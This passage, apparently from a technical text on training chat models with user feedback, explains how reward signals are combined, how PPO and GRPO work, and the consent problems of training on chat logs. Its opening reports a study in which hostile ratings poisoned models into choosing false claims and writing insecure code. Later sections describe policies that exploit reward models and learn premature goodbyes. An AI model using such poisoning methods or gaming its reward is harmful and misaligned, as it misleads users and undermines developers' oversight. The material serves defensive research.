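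Malicious users are harder to outweigh because their ratings all push in the same direction. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker who could only write prompts and rate the model's replies. They trained models with seven billion parameters on a mix of the attacker's ratings and ordinary ones. With 200 hostile ratings among 2,000, a model chose a false claim about an invented animal in up to 65% of two-option questions, compared with 5% before.

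Adding honest feedback gave little protection against hostile ratings. In a test with false financial news, the model still chose the false answer 73% of the time when 100 hostile ratings were mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones, compared with 34% without any hostile ratings. The number of hostile ratings mattered more than their share of the data, perhaps because the ordinary ratings concerned other subjects and did not contradict them.

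The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. Even when 5,000 of the 10,000 ratings were hostile, the false content appeared in only 16% of answers. Insecure code was an exception, appearing in 60% of solutions with just 200 hostile ratings. Hillel and colleagues used DPO and KTO, a related method that trains the policy directly on single good-or-bad labels. With PPO, the hostile ratings would first have to mislead the reward model, and the policy would then have to write the false claim itself before the reward could reinforce it. Hillel and colleagues didn't test whether this makes the attack harder.

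Since dilution is a poor defence, a developer should limit how many ratings one account can contribute, especially on one subject, and look for groups of accounts that rate similar prompts in the same way. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) lists similar safeguards in the public Chatbot Arena, including bot protection, detection of malicious users and a limit on votes from each internet address. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) shows that someone who can recognise a model's replies can significantly reorder the top of a leaderboard by voting selectively. It recommends, among other measures, making voters prove their identity, which is easier in an app where users already have accounts.

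### Permission to train on chats

A developer who removes names from a chat may still not be allowed to use it. Han and colleagues analysed de-identified conversations under the Meta platform's terms of service, and an internal review board judged that their study posed minimal risk. ChatGPT users can opt out of having their conversations used for training, but the opt-out doesn't cover conversations they rate.

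Permission can also become uncertain when a company changes hands. Character.AI, a large companion service, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and put its platform up for sale. Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed the sale of user data (Giella, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). They argued that the company had promised users it would never sell their data (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*). An early version of the deal depended on a court order to transfer the chats without asking users for permission again (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*).

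On December 2, Character.AI named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition the winning bidder, with a bid worth over $32 million (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The court had scheduled a hearing on the sale for December 7 and 8. Under the proposed terms, the buyer gets the platform and adult users' accounts and chat histories, but not the accounts or data of users under 18. Character.AI denies that it is selling to a data buyer, because the new owner will keep running the service, but its announcement sets no limits on training with the chats.

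The sale also includes Character.AI's models. If the company trained any of them on minors' conversations, withholding the accounts won't remove what those models have already learned.

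## Combining the three signals into a reward

PPO needs a single number for each reply, but the three signals are a mix of pairs and single-reply labels. A developer can merge the data before training one reward model, or train several reward models and merge their scores. They can also keep a signal out of the reward and use it to set a limit or choose training examples.

### One reward model for every pair

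The simplest design puts the pairs from all three signals into one dataset and trains one Bradley–Terry model on them. This excludes any thumbs-up on a response that isn't paired with another. The model produces a single score, so the developer doesn't have to set weights for combining the signals.

The weights still exist, but they depend on how many pairs each source supplies. Suppose regeneration pairs favour a flattering reply over an honest one 70% of the time, while synthetic pairs built from complaints about flattery favour the honest reply 95% of the time. With ten regeneration pairs for each synthetic one, the flattering reply wins in the pooled data with probability

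$$\frac{10 \times 0.70 + 1 \times 0.05}{11} \approx 0.64$$

The honest reply gets the higher score only if there are fewer than 2.25 regeneration pairs per synthetic pair. An app with millions of retries a day will exceed that ratio unless the developer sets each source's share of the training data. Changing a share later requires retraining the reward model.

Anthropic had a similar problem in 2022 when it trained a single reward model on pairs labelled for helpfulness and pairs labelled for harmlessness. According to *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024), the policy exploited the harmlessness part of the score, and Anthropic's researchers raised the share of helpfulness data to work around this. Pooling works better when the signals rarely conflict. Chai's joint model of continuations and retries, for instance, did about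 as well as separate models.

### Adding weighted scores

With one reward model per signal, the developer can see the trade-off and change it without retraining them. *Building and Aligning a Dialogue LLM with User Data and RL* gives a weighted sum as the simple baseline:

$$R(x,y) = \sum_k w_k\, r_k(x,y)$$

The numbers in this example are invented. Reply A gives Mara sound advice about her driving test, and reply B is warmer but less useful. The reward weights helpfulness at 0.7, safety at 0.3 and user approval at *w*.

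| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | User approval | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.83 + 0.1*w* |
| B | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.69 + 0.9*w* |

Without the approval term, A's reward is 0.14 higher than B's. B's approval score is 0.8 higher than A's, so B has the higher reward when the approval weight *w* is above 0.14/0.8, or 0.175. At a weight of 0.1, A's reward is 0.84 and B's is 0.78, and at 0.3, A's is 0.86 and B's is 0.96.

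That threshold holds for only one scale of the approval scores, so a weight of 0.3 can't be interpreted without knowing which scale was used. If the scores were uncorrected probabilities from Meta's model of heart reactions, correcting them for the extra hearts in its training data would raise the threshold to about 1.9, while adding log-odds instead of probabilities would lower it to about 0.03.

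Bradley–Terry scores have an arbitrary zero point. In a plain sum, moving it shifts the total for every reply to the same message by the same amount, so the differences between those replies stay the same. The zero point does matter when a developer sets a minimum score, multiplies scores together or compares replies to different messages.

*Building and Aligning a Dialogue LLM with User Data and RL* suggests that a developer could learn the weights from past logs, choosing those that best predict a business goal such as seven-day retention. As with Meta's figures on hearts and return visits, thumbs-ups might predict retention only because loyal users give more of them, and the fitted weight on thumbs-ups would then be too high. An A/B test of several weightings would avoid this problem, but the developer would have to train a separate policy for each one.

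### Putting the scores on one scale

If a developer adds raw scores, the score that varies most has the most influence on training. GRPO subtracts the group's mean from each reply's total reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training raises or lowers that reply's probability. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) proved in *MO-GRPO* that when the rewards are uncorrelated, each one's correlation with the advantage equals its own standard deviation divided by that of the total. For two uncorrelated rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the total's standard deviation is √26, or about 5.1, so the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98 and the first reward has little effect on training.

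They demonstrated the effect by training small models to translate English into readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another, which varied more, for readability. Llama 3.2 3B's readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example it answered in easy English, which scored 0.99 for readability. A judge model preferred its output to the untrained model's only 35.6% of the time, compared with 68.8% when the researchers normalised each reward separately before adding them.

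The normalised sum is

$$A(x,y) = \sum_k w_k\, \frac{r_k(x,y) - \mu_k}{s_k}$$

where μ*<sub>k</sub>* and *s<sub>k</sub>* are the mean and standard deviation of score *k*. Subtracting the mean of the replies to the same message removes the arbitrary zero point, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the units.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong et al., 2026) gives another reason to normalise before adding. Suppose a reply can earn one point for each of two tests, and GRPO draws two replies per prompt. Normalising totals of 0 and 1 gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. Totals of 0 and 2 give the same advantages, although passing both tests is a bigger achievement than passing one. Normalising each test's scores separately and then adding them gives −1.41 and 1.41 when the totals are 0 and 2. Separate normalisation raised the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to use software tools from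 30.2% to 32.8%, averaged over five runs.

Normalising scores within a group of replies to the same message can turn a trivial difference into a strong training signal. If four replies have safety scores of 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.91, the last one gets an advantage of 1.5, exactly as if the scores had been 0, 0, 0 and 1. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) instead takes the mean and standard deviation over a whole training batch, and adds its auxiliary rewards to the main one with weights of at most 0.1. For Bradley–Terry scores, a sensible compromise is to subtract each conversation's mean and then divide by the standard deviation of the results across the batch.

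Normalisation doesn't weight scores by their reliability. For example, two reward models might measure the same quality, which has a variance of 1, with error variances of 1 and 4. The best estimate of that quality gives the noisier model a quarter of the other's weight. Adding the normalised scores gives it 63%, because dividing by the standard deviation only partly discounts noise. The developer therefore has to check each model against trusted judgments and lower the weights of unreliable signals by hand.

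Even then, changing a weight may not change how the policy trades off the rewards. Liu, Dong and colleagues trained a model on competition maths with one reward for correct answers and another for staying under a length limit. The length limit was much easier to meet, and cutting its reward's weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference to how often answers were too long. Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. On AIME, a set of hard competition problems, accuracy rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, although the share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%.

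In the example above, a developer could count approval only when helpfulness is at least 0.7. B would then get no credit for its warmth, and A would score higher whatever the weight. The evidence for this approach comes from tasks with checkable answers, whereas a helpfulness score for a companion's reply is a prediction that may be wrong.

### The log-sigmoid transformation

A weighted sum also lets an excellent score on one quality make up for a bad one on another. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues proposed to transform each score before adding it:

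$$\tilde r_k(x,y) = \log \sigma\big(r_k(x,y) - r_k^{\text{ref}}(x)\big)$$

Here *r*<sup>ref</sup> is the score of a good-enough reference reply to the same message. Under the Bradley–Terry model, σ of the difference is the probability that the new reply beats the reference. Adding the logs of these probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the sum is the log probability that the reply is good in every respect, provided that the judgments are independent given the message and reply.

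In one example, a reply has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each of two qualities, while another has chances of 45% and 99%. Each reply's raw scores add up to 4.39. After the transformation, the balanced reply has a joint probability of 0.81 and the uneven one 0.45, so training favours the balanced reply by a factor of 1.8.

The transformation also reduces the benefit of improving a reply that is already good. Suppose the KL penalty has a coefficient of 1 and a reply's chance of beating the reference rises from 99% to 99.9%. The ideal policy becomes ten times as likely to write that reply with raw scores, but only 1.01 times as likely with transformed scores. The smaller factor is safer because a reward model is unlikely to distinguish such replies reliably.

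Wang, Nagpal and colleagues tested this with PPO on public helpfulness and harmlessness data. They estimated the reference for helpfulness from 64 replies by the SFT model, and for harmlessness they used variations on "I can't answer that". The transformed sum beat the best weighted sum of raw scores at every distance from the SFT model. When they trained on each quality separately, the policy also relied less on tricks such as formatting everything as a list or telling people to see a professional. Subtracting the reference without applying the log-sigmoid made no difference, and applying the log-sigmoid without subtracting a reference made results worse.

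Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reported less favourable results in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*. They trained the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 with PPO under several versions of a single reward, then compared each result with the SFT model on AlpacaEval 2, adjusting for length. With the raw reward, the trained model won 0.1% of comparisons, because it had learned to exploit the reward model. The log-sigmoid transformation raised this to 47.6%, which was still slightly worse than the SFT model. Rescaling the reward between its running minimum and maximum gave 67.0%, and using σ of the difference without the logarithm gave 70.8%. Dividing by the standard deviation gave 0.03%, so although this kind of normalisation can balance several rewards, it does not stop a policy from exploiting one of them.

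This experiment used only one reward, so it doesn't test whether the log-sigmoid is a good way to combine several. It does suggest that a bounded reward is safer under PPO, and σ stays between 0 and 1 while its logarithm has no lower limit. However, if two replies have a 2% and a 0.1% chance of beating a safety reference, their σ values differ by only 0.019, while their logarithms differ by 3. A bounded safety reward therefore penalizes the worst replies barely more than the merely bad ones.

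For a classifier that predicts heart reactions, the equivalent transformation is the log of the predicted probability, with no reference reply. When hearts are as rare as 0.1%, doubling the probability adds 0.69 whether it rises from 0.1% to 0.2% or from 1% to 2%. The benefit of making replies more heart-worthy therefore hardly diminishes, and the transformation gives almost no protection against over-optimisation.

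### What happened when Meta rewarded hearts

Han and colleagues ran the most direct public test of a user signal in a combined reward. They trained three versions of the Meta AI assistant from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, changing only the weight on P[Love], their model of heart reactions. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3 in all three.

The helpfulness reward model scored replies to general and reasoning prompts, the safety model scored replies to prompts designed to provoke harm, and the P[Love] model scored replies to prompts from live traffic. The weights set the balance of training between these tasks. Training used iterative best-of-four sampling with a KL penalty instead of PPO, and ran for about 10,000 steps.

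A live A/B test then compared the three versions, with at least a million prompts for each.

| Outcome | P[Love] weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in rate of heart reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Mean P[Love] score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Mean helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Wrongly refused requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
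| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The larger gain is well established but amounts to about 280 extra hearts per million replies. The 95% confidence interval for the smaller gain runs from under 1% to 19%. The intervals for both gains are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one person may send many.

Han and colleagues report helpfulness losses of 4% and 16%, but percentages are hard to interpret for a Bradley–Terry score because its zero is arbitrary. The differences of 0.07 and 0.25 points are more informative. They mean that, in a typical comparison, the helpfulness model would give the version without P[Love] about a 52% and 56% chance of being preferred, respectively. Safety violations rose by about the same amount at both weights, whereas the loss of helpfulness grew with the weight.

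The assistant's tone became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. At the highest weight, it sometimes said goodbye repeatedly, usually when the user's message was unclear. Both versions trained on P[Love] asked about half as many follow-up questions. A companion like this might respond to Mara's news about her test with a blessing and a goodbye.

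The separate prompt sets probably made it easier for the policy to learn to end conversations too soon. Han and colleagues chose them because each reward model worked best on the kind of prompt it was trained on. But on the prompts scored by P[Love], the policy received no helpfulness penalty for an early goodbye, so only the KL penalty discouraged it. They suggest, but did not test, using P[Love] only when the helpfulness score is high, which would allow a goodbye when the user is leaving and discourage it otherwise.

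### Setting a limit instead of a weight

Some qualities are poor candidates for trading at a fixed rate. A developer may want the most engaging replies available as long as harm stays below a set level. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, trained a reward model *R* for helpfulness and a separate cost model *C* for harm, then used both to solve

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] \le -d$$

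where *d* sets how strict the limit is. In practice, the policy maximises *R* − λ*C*, and training adjusts the multiplier λ as it goes. While average cost is above the limit, λ rises and harm counts for more. Once cost is below the limit, λ falls towards zero and helpfulness takes over. A fixed weight can't respond in this way when the policy changes.

The limit requires a cost score whose zero point has a fixed meaning, which pairwise comparisons alone can't provide. Dai and colleagues therefore had annotators label each reply as safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm, and added a classification term to the loss that trains the cost model to score unsafe replies above zero and safe ones below. Human evaluators found that Alpaca-7B, a small early chat model, became both more helpful and less harmful over three rounds of training.

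Because the limit applies to the average, many harmless replies can offset a terrible one. If 99 replies have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 50, the average is −0.49. A limit on average helpfulness would have the same weakness. In Meta's experiment, a minimum of 1.45 would have rejected the version with the highest P[Love] weight, but a policy could still meet it while saying goodbye too soon in a small share of conversations. A rule for each reply is stricter, and *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) includes a veto of this kind to stop image models from exploiting the rest of the reward.

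Newer methods mostly change how strict the limit is or how training enforces it. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes HC-RLHF, which replaces the limit on the average with a guarantee that holds with high confidence, and RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs. Its own method applies the trade-off during generation, without changing the model's weights. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes replacing the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) requires every policy tried during training to stay within the limits. This requirement matters most when users talk to a model while it is still learning, and less when a developer trains offline and releases only the finished model.

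A dialogue model will probably need both weights and limits. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) sets out the general form, with fixed weights for "soft" objectives and adjustable multipliers for "hard" ones. Helpfulness and approval could be soft, while safety and a fault such as Orla's forgetfulness could be hard. The complaint provides a limit for that fault, for example that no more than 1% of replies may ask for a fact the user has already stated. If no policy can meet the limit, though, its multiplier λ keeps rising until the reward depends almost entirely on that fault.

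### Using a signal only to pick examples

Nie and colleagues took the most cautious approach to user signals in Meta's social chats. They kept annotators' choices as the main reward because they could control the quality of that data. They also trained models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes, give a heart, thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or write feedback. They kept only the models for continuing and thumbs-ups, whose rankings of versions broadly matched those of the annotators' reward model in a small study. They left both out of the reinforcement learning reward because they found them too easy to exploit.

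Instead, the two scores help rank rejection samples. For each recent message from live traffic, the pipeline picks a suitable model from a pool, which includes larger models that Meta never deployed, and generates several replies. If the best reply's reward passes a threshold, that reply becomes SFT data for the next version. If the annotators' reward model scored two of Orla's replies almost equally, a higher predicted chance of a thumbs-up could determine which one is used to train the next model.

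As in Chai's best-of-four selection, the scores are used only to choose among replies that a model has already written, which limits the damage a flawed signal can do. But bias can still enter the SFT data. If the thumbs-up model gives farewells higher scores, the data will contain more of them, and the effect may grow as Nie and colleagues rebuild the dataset for each version. A fixed threshold can also exclude too many long conversations, which their reward model tended to score lower.

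The two Meta teams' results don't show which role is better for user signals. Han and colleagues showed that including a signal in the reward can change live behaviour, with clear side effects. Nie and colleagues changed several things in each version, so their A/B tests don't isolate the effect of the extra ranking scores.

### Where each signal can enter

The same record can serve more than one purpose. Mara's thumbs-up could help select a reply for SFT and also train a reward model, but any bias in it could then affect the policy through both uses. The table lists the options for an app like Orla's. The accounts from Chai and Meta support several entries in the first two columns, but none of them describes using a limit based on a user signal.

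| Signal | Starting policy | Reward model | Prompt choice | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User-selected responses | Imitate kept replies that also pass a quality check | Pair kept replies with regenerated ones, or predict regenerations | Messages whose replies users often regenerate | Maximum predicted rate of regeneration |
| User preference data | Imitate highly rated replies, or use predicted ratings to rank new samples | Train on votes as pairs, and on thumbs or hearts as single labels | Conversations with thumbs-downs or "both bad" votes | Maximum predicted rate of thumbs-downs |
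| Synthetic preference data | Imitate corrected replies, or train on the pairs with DPO | Add pairs that isolate the fault | Conversations in which the fault occurred, plus similar ones in which it should not be corrected | Maximum share of replies that show the fault |

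## Running PPO on a dialogue reward

PPO uses the combined reward, which scores replies, to update the model that writes them. As Lambert describes it, the usual setup needs four models: the policy, the reward model, a frozen copy of the starting policy as the reference model, and a value function that predicts how well a half-written reply will turn out.

### One reply, token by token

Suppose the developer draws Mara's conversation from the log, up to her message about the driving test, and the policy writes a new reply. To keep the arithmetic short, let the reply have three tokens: "Oh", "no" and the end-of-reply marker. The reward model gives the whole reply a score of 1.2.

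This score counts as a reward on the last token only. Every token also incurs its share of the KL penalty, so token *t* earns

$$r_t = -\beta \log\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} + \mathbb{1}[t=T]\,R(x,y)$$

Here *x* is the conversation, *y<sub>t</sub>* is the *t*-th token of the reply *y*, *y<sub><t</sub>* are the tokens before it, and *T* is the number of tokens in the reply. π<sub>old</sub> is the policy that generated the reply, π<sub>ref</sub> is the reference model, β is the penalty weight, and *R*(*x*, *y*) is the combined reward. The symbol 𝟙[*t* = *T*] equals 1 for the last token and 0 for the others.

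The logarithm measures how much more probable the policy makes a token than the reference model does. If the logarithms for the three tokens are 0.2, 0.1 and −0.1, and β is 0.1, the tokens receive rewards of −0.02, −0.01 and 1.2 + 0.01 = 1.21. The last token gets a small bonus because the policy makes it less probable than the reference model does. Such bonuses can't outweigh the penalties on average, because the sum of the logarithms, averaged over many of the policy's replies, is the KL divergence, which is never negative.

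The return *G<sub>t</sub>* is the sum of the rewards from token *t* to the end. For the first token it is

$$G_1 = -0.02 - 0.01 + 1.21 = 1.18$$

Developers of dialogue models rarely discount later rewards, or make them count for less, because the score applies to the whole reply. Discounting is common in many other uses of reinforcement learning.

The value function has predicted a return *V*<sub>1</sub> of 0.9 before the first token. The difference between the return and the prediction is the advantage:

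$$A_1 = G_1 - V_1 = 1.18 - 0.9 = 0.28$$

The reply was better than expected, so PPO raises the probability of "Oh" at this point in the conversation. If the return had been below 0.9, PPO would have lowered that probability. Subtracting the prediction from the return leaves the average update unchanged but makes individual updates less noisy. The value function is then updated too, usually by reducing the squared difference between its prediction and the return.

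Most implementations use a refinement called generalised advantage estimation, which relies partly on the value function's later predictions:

$$\delta_t = r_t + V_{t+1} - V_t, \qquad A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

Each δ is the prediction error at one token, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how heavily errors at later tokens count toward a token's advantage. If the predictions before the second and third tokens are 1.0 and 1.1, and the prediction after the last token is zero, the errors are 0.08, 0.09 and 0.11. With λ = 1, the first token's advantage is their sum, 0.28 again, and with the common setting of 0.95 it is 0.265. The difference is larger in longer replies. In a 60-token reply with λ = 0.95, the first token gets only 5% of the error at the last one, so a good opening gets most of its credit from value predictions that rise soon after it.

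### The clipped objective

Generating replies is slow, so developers often take several gradient steps on the same batch. After the first step the policy is no longer quite the one that wrote the replies. PPO tracks the change in each token's probability as a ratio and uses it in the objective that it maximises:

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}, \qquad J_t = \min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)$$

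π<sub>θ</sub> is the policy with its current weights θ. The clip function replaces any ratio below 1 − ε or above 1 + ε with the nearer limit. PPO averages *J<sub>t</sub>* over the tokens in the batch.

Suppose earlier steps have made "Oh" 1.3 times as probable, and ε is 0.2. The unclipped term is 1.3 × 0.28 = 0.364 and the clipped term is 1.2 × 0.28 = 0.336. The objective is the smaller of the two, 0.336. This value no longer depends on the ratio, so its gradient is zero and no longer raises the probability of "Oh".

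If the value function had predicted 1.46 instead, the advantage would have the opposite sign. The two terms would be −0.364 and −0.336, and PPO would use the smaller, −0.364, which is the unclipped one. The gradient would therefore remain, and PPO would lower the token's probability. A bad token can become more probable during training because all tokens share the same weights, and clipping here would remove the gradient PPO needs to reverse that increase.

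| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Objective | Effect on the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | 1.3 | 0.364 | 0.336 | 0.336 | None |
| 0.28 | 0.7 | 0.196 | 0.224 | 0.196 | More probable |
| −0.28 | 1.3 | −0.364 | −0.336 | −0.364 | Less probable |
| −0.28 | 0.7 | −0.196 | −0.224 | −0.224 | None |

Clipping restrains the policy only within a batch. The next batch starts from a new π<sub>old</sub>, so a token whose probability rises by 20% in each of ten batches ends up about six times as probable. The KL penalty counters this drift because the reference model stays fixed. If the developer takes only one gradient step per batch, the ratio is always 1 and clipping never acts, so the KL penalty is the main restraint. Lambert notes that taking one step per batch is common with language models, but the Tülu 3 project took four passes over each batch for its 8- and 70-billion-parameter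 models. It took only one for its 405-billion-parameter model, to keep training stable.

The KL penalty is weaker than it may seem. The policy that maximises the penalised reward multiplies the reference model's probability for each reply by a factor proportional to exp(*R*/β). With β = 0.1, a one-point advantage in reward over another reply would multiply a reply's relative probability by e<sup>10</sup>, or about 22,000. Real runs stop well before the policy reaches this optimum, so the length of the run also limits how far the policy moves, and a developer who trains for longer may need a larger β.

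### Settings from a published run

In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) reproduced an early OpenAI project that trained models to summarise Reddit posts. They used β = 0.05, ε = 0.2 and λ = 0.95, and took four passes over each batch of 512 summaries until the policy had generated a million. GPT-3.5 rated the summaries from their best model, which had 6.9 billion parameters, above human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. Summaries are shorter and easier to judge than conversations, so these settings are only a starting point for a companion app.

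Some of their practical advice does carry over. They started the value function from the reward model's weights, which gives better early updates than starting from scratch. They also turned off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, because it changes a token's probability from one calculation to the next. The ratio would then differ from 1 before the model had learned anything.

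Replies without an end marker need separate treatment, because the reward model learns to score a reply at that marker and its output is meaningless without one. Huang and colleagues gave every such reply a fixed reward of −1. Nie and colleagues found a similar problem in Meta's social chats, where the model sometimes repeated itself until it reached the length limit. They added a penalty for long replies during reinforcement learning and changed the DPO stages, after which these loops became 57.8% less common in live traffic.

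### Why PPO can't replay the replies users kept

Mara's log already contains a reply she liked, the sandbank story. Giving PPO this reply would take less compute than generating a new one, but PPO's updates assume that the current policy, or one very close to it, wrote the replies.

In principle, a developer can correct for an older author by importance sampling, which weights each reply by how much more probable the current policy makes it:

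$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{log}}(y \mid x)} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{log}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where π<sub>log</sub> is the model that wrote the logged reply. The trouble is the product. Replies from Meta's characters average between 50 and 65 tokens. If the current policy makes each of 60 tokens just 1.05 times as probable, the weight is 1.05<sup>60</sup>, or about 19. If it makes each token 0.95 times as probable, the weight is 0.05. Put the first reply in a batch with 20 others that each have a weight of 1, and it supplies nearly half of the total weight.

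PPO avoids such extreme weights by using each token's own ratio and ignoring the change in probability of the tokens before it. This approximation is good for a reply that the policy wrote a few gradient steps ago, but not for an old one. A token ratio of 1.05 is well within the usual clip range of 0.8 to 1.2, so PPO would update on the old reply as if it were fresh, although its true weight is 19. GSPO, a variant of GRPO that Lambert describes, computes one ratio for the whole reply, the geometric mean of the token ratios, which here is 1.05. Its default clip range is much narrower, from 0.9997 to 1.0004, so the old reply would have no effect on the policy if its advantage were positive.

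User selection causes a second error, which model probabilities alone can't correct. The set of kept replies includes only those that the old model wrote and a user kept, and the app doesn't record how likely the user was to keep each one. The set also contains few bad replies for comparison. A value function trained on it would learn to expect good replies, and PPO would make kept replies that scored below this high average less likely.

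User data therefore enters PPO through the starting policy, the prompts and the reward model. A developer who wants kept replies to influence PPO more directly can add an imitation term:

$$J_{\text{total}} = J_{\text{PPO}} + c\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{kept}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here *D*<sub>kept</sub> is the set of kept replies and *c* sets the strength of the term. The term is the SFT loss with its sign reversed. It needs no ratio because it raises the probability of a given text, whoever wrote it. OpenAI trained some InstructGPT models with a similar term, based on general text instead of kept replies, to preserve skills that PPO had weakened. With kept replies, the term would also teach the policy any faults that users had tolerated.

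### Two meanings of "offline PPO"

In *Building and Aligning a Dialogue LLM with User Data and RL*, "offline" means that the developer doesn't update the model while people are chatting with it. The post describes its algorithm as similar to InstructGPT's, in which the policy generates new replies throughout training. This suggests that the conversations and feedback come from the log, but PPO learns from new replies.

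In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) use the term "offline PPO" to mean training on a fixed set of replies without ever updating the model in the denominator of PPO's probability ratio. They cite earlier work in which this version performed about as well as ordinary DPO. A developer who trains on logged replies this way would therefore take on PPO's complexity without its main benefit.

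They measured that benefit in their own experiments by training Llama 3 8B with DPO, GRPO and KTO, first on a fixed set of replies that other models had written and then on replies that Llama wrote during training. The same reward model scored both sets of replies, and Llama saw the same number of examples from each. On AlpacaEval 2, training on Llama's own replies gave 1.3 to 1.6 times the win rate of training on the fixed set.

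However, GRPO on the fixed replies matched GRPO on fresh ones, and ran more than six times as fast, once Liu and colleagues made two changes to the training. After each step, they updated the denominator of each token's ratio to the policy from the step before, and they limited the ratio to between 0.22 and 4.48 before it entered the loss. They derived the method from a theory of how people misjudge probabilities in gambling. That theory may not apply to chat, but the measured results don't depend on it.

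Old replies are therefore more useful than the importance weights suggest, if the developer has the right ones. Liu and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model on two fixed sets of replies, and only one set matched the results of training on fresh replies. Both sets included good and bad replies, each with a score. They didn't test the method on replies that users had selected.

Even fresh replies are slightly out of date in large training systems. One program usually generates replies while another updates the weights, and the two can compute different probabilities from identical weights. A common correction multiplies each token's loss by the ratio of the two probabilities, capped at a number such as 2 so that no token dominates. Nie and colleagues included such a correction in their version of GRPO. Lambert also describes score centring, a 2026 method that removes a remaining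 bias, which moves the weights in the same direction whichever token the policy chose.

### GRPO, REINFORCE and online DPO

PPO's value function is typically another large language model, and developers have not settled on a way to train it. Several methods omit the value function and instead compare the scores of a group of replies sampled for the same message.

REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm than PPO, multiplies the gradient of a reply's log-probability by the reply's reward minus a baseline. It takes one step per batch and has no probability ratio or clipping. In the leave-one-out version, RLOO, the baseline is the average reward of the other replies in the group sampled for the same prompt. GRPO subtracts the average reward of the whole group and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It keeps PPO's ratio and clipping, and usually applies the KL penalty in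 the loss instead of the reward.

Online DPO turns the scores back into preferences. The policy writes several replies, the reward model's scores determine which one is "chosen" and which "rejected", and the policy then trains on the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_c) - h(y_r)\,]\big), \qquad h(y) = \log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

where *y<sub>c</sub>* is the chosen reply, *y<sub>r</sub>* is the rejected one, and *h*(*y*) is the gap between the policy's log-probability for a reply and the reference model's. The loss falls as the policy makes the chosen reply more probable, relative to the reference model, than the rejected one. Ordinary DPO uses the same formula on a fixed set of pairs.

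The table shows how the methods would treat four replies to Mara. It assumes that online DPO pairs the best reply with the worst.

| Score | RLOO advantage | GRPO advantage | Online DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.80 | 1.39 | Chosen |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 | Unused |
| 0.4 | −0.27 | −0.46 | Unused |
| 0.2 | −0.53 | −0.93 | Rejected |

Online DPO would form the same pair if the top score were 12 instead of 1.2. That protects it from exaggerated scores but also discards information about how much better the best reply was.

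RLOO and GRPO give every token in a reply the same advantage. Suppose Orla writes three sympathetic sentences and then asks whether Mara has any brothers or sisters, and this mistake puts the score below the group's average. GRPO then makes the whole reply less probable, including the sympathetic sentences. A good value function would predict a high return until the question and a low one after it, so PPO could apply most of the correction to the question. Over many groups, GRPO can still learn the difference, because sympathetic replies without the question score well.

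Averaging the loss within each reply, as standard GRPO does, can also affect reply length. Each token in a 20-token reply then has three times the weight of a token in a 60-token reply with the same advantage, so a bad long reply is penalized less per token than a bad short one. Developers can avoid this by averaging over all the tokens in the batch, though long replies then have more total influence.

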